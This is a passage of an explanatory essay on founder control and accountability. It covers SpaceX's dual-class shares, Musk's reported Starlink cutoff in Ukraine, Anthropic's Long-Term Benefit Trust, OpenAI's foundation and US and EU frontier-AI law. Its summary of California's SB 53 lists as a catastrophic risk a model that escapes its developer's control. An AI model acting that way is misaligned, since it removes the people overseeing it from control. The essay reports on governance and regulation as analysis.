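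Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor and a leading critic of dual-class shares, called the removal clause "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. Meta's board has that power, but SpaceX's does not. Zuckerberg's offer letter makes him an employee at will, so Meta's directors could legally dismiss him. He could then use his votes to replace them, but the dispute would at least be public.

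Musk could also sell nearly all his shares without losing this protection. When an owner sells a Class B share, it normally turns into a Class A share, so Musk's sales would shrink the class along with his holding. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than that, about 3.6% of the company, to hold a majority of the class. Huang's stake in Nvidia was almost the same size but gave him no such protection.

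SpaceX is also what Nasdaq calls a controlled company, meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors and can let people who are not independent choose board candidates and set executives' pay. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of these exemptions. At Meta, a committee made up entirely of independent directors chooses candidates and sets pay. The committee has little to decide about Zuckerberg's pay, because he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or share awards.

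Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can normally still sue. Delaware lets the owner of a single share bring the kind of oversight suit that Boeing's directors faced, but SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. In May 2025, as part of an effort to attract companies, the Texas legislature passed a law that lets a company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before bringing such a suit (A&O Shearman, *Texas court upholds first SB 29 shareholding threshold bylaw*). SpaceX adopted the full 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Shareholders may pool their holdings to reach it.

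The first test of the law concerned Southwest Airlines. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of the company's roughly 491 million shares, sued its directors for ending free checked bags. Southwest had adopted the 3% rule after he sent his formal demand but before he sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) presents this as protection against meritless litigation. The law firm had filed a brief supporting the law and also advised SpaceX on its listing. The firm has a point about Gusinsky, who was challenging the kind of business decision that courts usually leave to directors. But the same rule would stop a pension fund with $10 billion of SpaceX shares and evidence of serious wrongdoing from bringing such a suit, unless other shareholders joined it to reach 3%.

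Shareholders who meet the 3% threshold face other obstacles. A plaintiff must prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to one Texas court, with arbitration as a fallback, and they rule out juries and class actions. Even to put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must hold 3% for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the voting power, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him.

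### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Reuters (2025) reported that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. "We have to do this," the engineer told colleagues, according to one of three people familiar with the order. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

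Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for a failed attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the order did not decide the campaign.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but identified no errors. Musk did not respond to Reuters, although he had written four months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or why, but the three sources believed he feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. Witnesses said the outage lasted anywhere from several hours to several days. The episode is separate from a better-known one in Crimea, where Musk says he refused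 a Ukrainian request to switch coverage on.

If the sources are right, Musk's fear was not foolish, since some senior American officials shared it, and his decision may have been correct. But unlike those officials, who answered to an elected president, Musk answered to a company he controlled. This is a clear case of unchecked personal influence, because the people most affected did not know who had made the decision and had no way to appeal it. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations.

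Governments have since looked for protection outside SpaceX. The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023 to pay for coverage in Ukraine, and Poland uses several satellite systems despite the cost. Musk promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals" in a March 2025 post, which Zadorozhnyy quotes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. A person familiar with the views of Italy's president told Reuters that Italy needed assurances "more than Musk's word".

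### Why investors agree to this

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the most developed case for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They define idiosyncratic vision as a plan that the founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market return, but whose value the founder cannot prove to outsiders. Investors may lack the founder's information, or have it and still disagree. If they can dismiss the founder, they may do so just before the plan pays off. Control lets the founder see the plan through, and investors receive their share of the gains. On this view, founders want control mainly to carry out their plan, not to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

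A simpler version of the argument is that founder control protects a company from short-term market pressure. Google's founders warned share buyers in 2004 that they would fund "moonshots" that might fail or take a long time to pay off. Defenders also say that founders who could not keep control would keep their companies private, and ordinary investors would miss out on the growth.

Meta's recent history shows how hard it is to judge such claims. According to its proxy statement, $100 invested in Meta at the end of 2020 was worth $123 a year later and only $44 by the end of 2022, when Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. Many chief executives would have lost their jobs after such a fall. By the end of 2025 the investment was worth $243, so shareholders who would have dismissed him in 2022 might have regretted it. But $100 invested in Meta's peer group would have grown to $445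 over the same five years.

Another argument for founder control is unrelated to returns. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss can turn down profitable but dangerous business, which could prevent mission drift. Ordinary shareholders do not reliably protect the public either. Nvidia's shareholders, for example, welcomed Huang back before his board had finished investigating him. But a secure founder is equally free to abandon the mission, so this defence of dual-class shares depends on the founder's character.

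Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue the opposing case in two articles, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) and *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2018). They focus on the wedge, which is the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the profits. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company bears only that fraction of any loss. If a decision costs the company L and brings the founder a personal benefit worth G, the founder gains whenever G is greater than sL. For example, a decision that cost Meta $1 billion would cost Zuckerberg about $134 million, so he would come out ahead if it were worth $150 million to him in some other way. A founder who owned 3.6% of the company would come out ahead with any benefit above $36 million.

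The benefit could be money, fame, political influence or the pleasure of winning an argument. It could also come through another company. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so he controlled both the buyer and the seller. He also runs Tesla, which has several joint projects with SpaceX, and SpaceX's charter allows him to compete with it. The terms of such deals may be fair, but outside shareholders have little power to insist on fair terms. Musk's large stake reduces the danger for now, since he bears nearly half of any loss at SpaceX. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry that founders can sell shares over the years and keep control, so the gap between their votes and their financial stake tends to widen.

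Their other objection is that people and industries change. An excellent leader at 30 may be a poor one at 60, and the reasons for trusting a founder when the company lists are weak evidence of the founder's judgement decades later. Sumner Redstone still controlled the media company Viacom at 92, while a California court was hearing a challenge to his mental competence.

### What happens to the value of the company

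Researchers have tried to settle this argument by comparing share prices. The standard study is *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick. At an ordinary company, insiders' share of the votes equals their share of the profits, so nobody can tell which of the two affects the company's value. At dual-class companies the two differ, so their effects can be studied separately. *Extreme Governance* examined American dual-class companies from the 1990s and early 2000s, where insiders on average held roughly 60% of the votes and were entitled to roughly 40% of the profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profits and less when they had a larger share of the votes.

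This could have happened because founders of weaker companies insist on more votes. To address that possibility, the study used facts that help predict a dual-class structure but should not directly affect the company's value, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimated effects stayed about the same size but became less statistically certain. The study therefore supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's account of incentives but does not quite prove that the votes caused the damage.

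Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied how the valuation of dual-class companies changes with age. They matched American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2019 and followed both after listing. They measured valuation by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. In an earlier draft, *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuations*, they found that dual-class companies had a 13% higher Q at the end of the listing year but traded at a discount six to nine years later. In the published article they conclude more cautiously that the premium tends to disappear as companies age, possibly because the wedge between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake widens.

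Both sides can use this result. The study found some evidence that the early premium reflects founders' unusual vision and skill, as Goshen and Hamdani would expect. Its disappearance fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about permanent control. But *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), a summary by the same authors on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that companies that started at a discount stayed at one, so investors' early doubts about a founder tended to last.

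All these studies measure how founder control affects shareholders. By that measure, a decision that endangered the public but raised profits would be a success, and cutting off an army's communications would matter only if it moved the share price. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether a founder is accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

### Founders who leave anyway

Aran and Pollman argue that lawyers exaggerate how secure these founders are. They describe a steady stream of founders who resigned under pressure although they had enough votes or other control to stay. The pressure came from poor results, legal trouble, employees, the public or the founder's personal life. Travis Kalanick had shares with extra votes when Uber's investors pushed him out in 2017. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork when he stepped down in 2019,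 after investors had balked at its planned listing.

Uber and WeWork both needed money from the people who wanted their founders gone. By contrast, Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and SpaceX has just raised $85.7 billion. Aran and Pollman accept that some founders stay on despite great pressure and that others return after leaving. They also say it is hard to measure how often founders leave under pressure, so their cases show only that voting control can fail to keep a founder in office.

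A founder with a majority of the votes leaves only by choosing to. This makes the people the founder listens to more important than they would be at Nvidia, where the directors could act without Huang's consent. A spouse or an old friend may be able to persuade a founder whom the other shareholders cannot outvote, but nobody else can arrange for them to do so.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes after a set time or event, so that every share has one vote. The event may be the founder's departure, death or incapacity, the sale of the high-vote shares, or a fall in the founder's stake below a certain level. Meta listed in 2012, so in 2019 a seven-year clause would have cut Zuckerberg's share of the vote to roughly his share of the company.

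SpaceX's Class B shares carry extra votes with no time limit. The shares lose those votes when their owners sell them, but there are exceptions for transfers to family members and various trusts, so Musk's heirs could inherit his control. Six days before the listing closed, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked Musk and his board for a single class of shares in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Failing that, the Council wanted the extra votes to end within seven years unless the holders of each class voted to extend them.

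The seven-year limit roughly matches the age at which Cremers and colleagues found that the premium had gone. They too suggested a vote on whether to continue, a set number of years after listing. The Council wants each class to vote separately on the extension, because a founder whose shares still carry ten votes each could otherwise approve it.

In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to ending a founder's control on a fixed date. They argue that nobody can know at listing when that control will stop being useful, and that a founder who is about to lose it may behave badly in the final years, for example by selling the company too early. They prefer clauses tied to events, such as the founder leaving or selling most of their shares. These clauses deal well with the widening wedge between a founder's votes and ownership, but they do nothing about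 a founder who keeps both the shares and the job after losing perspective. For that case a fixed date is better, even an arbitrary one.

The Council writes that a growing share of dual-class companies now adopt sunset clauses that put a time limit on unequal voting rights, but it gives no figure. The companies that accept these clauses may not be the ones that need them most. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) found that founders with more bargaining power got a larger gap between their voting power and their ownership stake, and were less likely to accept a sunset clause. Investors eager to buy a company's shares have little leverage to demand one.

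Adding a clause later is harder still, because the founder controls the vote. One shareholder proposal, described in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to phase out Zuckerberg's extra votes, ideally within seven years. If Zuckerberg opposed such a proposal and every other shareholder supported it, it would receive 39% of the vote. The Council has therefore asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require companies that want to list to set time limits, but Nasdaq accepted SpaceX without one.

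## Trusts, foundations and charters that protect a mission

Shareholders who restrain a founder are usually protecting their money, which may not help people who own no shares. Some AI companies have therefore given part of the power over their board to a trust, foundation or special board whose job is to protect the company's mission. Members of these bodies should find it easier to refuse to release a product if they gain nothing from it. But investors, who would normally replace a bad board, have little power over them.

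Anthropic relies on trustees with no financial interest in the company to protect its mission, while OpenAI relies on a charitable foundation that owns about a quarter of the business. Both businesses are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

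### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can be generous to outsiders only if they can present this as good for shareholders in the long run. eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, sued the site's founders over a takeover defence they had justified as protecting its public-service culture. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the defence in 2010.

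A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the form lets Anthropic's board pursue the company's mission and the interests of people it materially affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director who turned down a profitable but dangerous contract would have a good legal defence.

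The public, however, cannot enforce the duty. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people affected, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so $2 million would be just over a millionth of the company. Many investors could meet that threshold, unlike SpaceX's 3% requirement for oversight suits.

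Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. A decision satisfies the law if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could approve it. A board would probably pass this test if, after a serious discussion, it released a risky model or withheld a safe one. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but the law does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it. This legal form mostly protects directors who already want to pursue the mission, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

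### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how they work together in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
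|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, through a single share | No |
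| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, with arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). According to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

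Four people were trustees when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four became known for work on AI safety, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024.

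The trust elects four of the seven directors. In early October its choices were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was vacant. The trust also advises the board and management, according to Anthropic's announcement of an earlier trustee. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

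The founders' Class F share decides nearly everything else that goes to a shareholder vote, including who fills the other three board seats. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that shareholders had to approve this arrangement before the listing. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But no single founder controls the Class F share, and if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three of his six co-founders, one of whom is his sister Daniela, the company's president, to direct its votes.

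The founders do not need a large financial stake to keep this control. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. This implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic, and a decision that cost the company $1 billion would cost them $2 million. Critics of dual-class shares would find this alarming, but founders with so little left to gain would also have less financial reason to abandon the mission.

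Unlike the trust's share, which never expires, the founders' Class F share is lost once fewer than three of them have been at their joint company for 90 days in a row. This sunset clause is tied to an event, so three founders who stayed for 30 years would keep control for all that time. When their control ends, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which will make a quick takeover by outside investors harder.

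### Who can overrule the trust

An ordinary change to Anthropic's charter needs the support of both the trust's directors and the founders, because under Delaware law a board must propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it. The trust itself may be less secure than the charter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the company had not published. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that the charter at the time set a voting threshold for changing the trust, but the author remained concerned.

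Anthropic rewrote its charter before listing. According to loops, by October 2026 converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. The charter gave shareholders no other way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

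That would leave the employees to decide any serious dispute between the founders and the trust. They can check founders who have lost their confidence. But OpenAI's staff sided with the founder in 2023, and Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, have a financial interest in their company's success. The people most likely to block an override are therefore under some of the same commercial pressure that the trust is supposed to resist.

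The prospectus also covers what would happen if someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. The mission would then depend on the balancing duty alone, which is very hard to enforce.

### A dispute over releasing a model

If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a powerful model that the trust's directors considered too dangerous, the directors would first have to hear about the danger in time. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, and Narasimhan was also running a large drug company. The charter in force that month entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. They do not include releasing a model to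 customers.

The directors would then have to treat the release as a decision for the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for this in the prospectus. But Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so a majority of directors could forbid the release even if management had not asked them.

The trust's directors would win by four votes to three with all the seats filled, but one of their seats was empty in early October, which would make the vote three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have approved the release himself. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, a count that includes empty seats. Jay Kreps had resigned from the vacant seat in May, and the trustees had left it empty for at least four months.

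If the trust's directors won the vote, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove them, because only the trust can do that. The directors could also dismiss Amodei if he ignored them, which SpaceX's board cannot do to Musk. The founders could ask the trustees to choose other directors, or ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. They could also threaten to resign together and take much of the staff with them, though they would lose the Class F share if they left.

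This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the trust will be more cautious than the founders. If the founders wanted to hold back a model and the trust's directors wanted to release it, the same four votes would prevail. Public investors would have almost no influence either way. They could sue over the balancing duty, but a board that had weighed the dangers and the lost revenue would have met the legal standard.

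### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. In the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake, because it alone appoints and removes the company's directors.

OpenAI could not safely restructure without the agreement of the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. These officials supervise charities on the public's behalf. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met several conditions, which it accepted in writing. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation may ordinarily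 weigh safety against profit. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no power this clear. By default, though, the founder, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker explains. To stop a release, the committee has to find out about a problem and overrule that decision.

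The committee might hesitate because the two boards overlap. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring Altman sat on both, so he was a member of the foundation board that oversaw the company board supervising him. Ellen Aprill, the Loyola professor, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

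Delaware's attorney general tried to limit this problem by requiring that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to comply. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, already served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

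Both men know the technology well enough to question what management tells them, and neither has a duty to the company's shareholders. But two directors cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board. If the other members wanted to replace Kolter as committee chair with a more compliant outsider, it isn't clear that the written conditions would stop them.

### Guardians who give way to money

A common worry is that mission guardians end up approving whatever the business needs, and OpenAI's history supports it. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap because investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit's directors agreed, and the attorneys general improved the terms but did not prevent the change.

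The conditions might not last either. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He said that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

Anthropic's trustees do not profit from the company, but they still have to consider its financial obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined contracts that the company filed with its prospectus. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The Broadcom notes pay for chips, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so if the full $42 billion were outstanding, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in the first year. Delaying a release could therefore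 put funding at risk while the debt grew. Google and Amazon hold mainly non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, but lenders and investors can also influence a company through contracts.

Mowshowitz also finds that the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies try to reassure potential investors, so this is weak evidence of mission drift. But it does show that listing shares makes a company answer to investors who prefer to hear less about the mission.

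### Guardians who overreach

In a 2026 paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise the opposite worry, arguing that guardians who answer to nobody may damage both the investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". Governance Intelligence summarises the paper in *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board's members largely chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Unilever kept control of the finances and appointed the chief executive. The two sides mostly kept their disagreements private until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Pension funds in several American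 states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever transferred the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The board sued but failed to win an injunction, and the dispute was settled that December.

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the board hurt investors and did not achieve its aim. The failure to stop the sales is clearer than the harm to investors. Fried and Reiter attribute part of a multibillion-dollar fall in Unilever's market value to the dispute, but this is hard to establish because Unilever was also struggling with rising costs and made an unpopular bid for a much larger business in the same period.

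Later events suggest the guardians were weak rather than dangerous. In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, alleging that the company had blocked statements supporting Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the brand had lost its independence. Unilever spun off its ice cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company.

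Magnum had by then declared the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unsuitable after an audit of the brand's charitable foundation. She rejected the audit as an attempt to discredit her. Magnum then introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which also ruled out other long-serving members. Magnum presented the limit as good governance, and many companies have one. But a parent company that can decide who is eligible to serve on an independent board can remove directors who oppose it.

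Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. They argue that the dismissal endangered investors' money and weakened the safety mission, since several prominent safety researchers later left. The case fits their argument only partly, because the outside review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to a decision to sacrifice profit for safety.

Of the two AI companies, Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic, because its investors could reportedly remove the guardians by a supermajority vote. They call this a "kill switch" and accept that it may also make the guardians less effective at protecting safety. They wrote before the listing, which left public investors with little voting power. If the founders and employees now control this vote, it protects investors only when both groups want what the investors want.

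Known cases probably exaggerate how often guardians overreach, because challenging a company leads to lawsuits and headlines, while quietly approving a dangerous product leaves outsiders nothing to study. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's lost to people who controlled the company's finances and licences, and those at OpenAI lost to people who controlled its staff and computing. Failed overreach can still do harm, but giving way seems to be the more common danger for a guardian with no money or staff of its own.

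### What happens when foundations own companies

Foundations have owned large companies in Denmark for generations, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, the founder transferred a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and cannot be sold. Economists once expected such companies to do badly because the people running them would not gain personally from higher profits.

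Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has spent much of his career testing this prediction. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well financially as others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that these companies borrowed less, survived longer and changed their managers less often. The lower turnover of managers could mean that foundations are patient with good managers or slow to remove bad ones.

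Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School also compared 113 foundation-owned companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, which they called "managerial distance". Companies performed better when the distance was greater. This is a correlation, and well-run foundations may choose to keep their distance. Still, it counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards and in favour of appointments like Kolter's and Christiano's.

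Danish foundations can also act decisively. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which held about 28% of the company's shares but 77% of the votes, disagreed with the directors about how quickly to renew the board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as company chair. The foundation could do this because it had the votes and a large fortune, and no founder could rally the staff against it. But the dispute was about the company's commercial performance, and the outcome reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable.

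The Danish results apply better to OpenAI, whose foundation also owns a large stake and chooses the directors, than to Anthropic's trust, which owns nothing of value and cannot fund a rival source of expertise. In both companies the founders are still in charge and helped to shape the bodies that supervise them, whereas most Danish foundations supervise hired managers long after the founder's death. Founders may also have handed unusually healthy businesses to their foundations, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is.

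The studies also measure profits, debt and survival, not harm to the public. A foundation's charter often requires it to keep the company going, which is different from protecting people from the company's products. The Augustinus Foundation, for example, supports art and music in Denmark and has long been a leading owner of Scandinavian Tobacco Group, a large cigar maker.

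## Regulators, courts and employees

Regulators and courts can act against Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg without winning a shareholder vote, because a company has to obey the law even if its founder can outvote investors. An engineer can also refuse an order without a vote, and the company needs employees to do the work.

Most AI law applies to the company, not the person who runs it. When a company pays a fine, the founder loses money only in proportion to their shares. A $1 million fine on Meta would cost Zuckerberg, who owns 13.4% of the company, about $134,000, and he would keep his job. A founder who breaks a rule that applies to them personally can lose their own money, position or liberty.

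### Rules that bind the company

California has regulated the most powerful AI models since January 1, 2026, under a law called SB 53. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) and signed SB 53 the following year. The law mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

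California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large AI developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and every three months it must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

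SB 53 requires the developer to follow a framework that it writes itself. A founder who no longer wants to follow a safety rule can therefore change it, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids the release of a dangerous model only if the company's own framework does. The public also learns little about incidents, because reports of them are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

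New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote it to resemble California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, so New York may add requirements later without passing another law.

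Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a first among the states. An auditor could catch a company that breaks its own framework. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can pass a compliance audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

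The European Union's AI Act is tougher than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market.

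| Rules | Start date | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; Commission fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
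| White House accord | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | None |

Law firms' summaries of New York's RAISE Act differ on the maximum penalty for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts it at $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which covers the later amendment, puts it at $1 million per violation.

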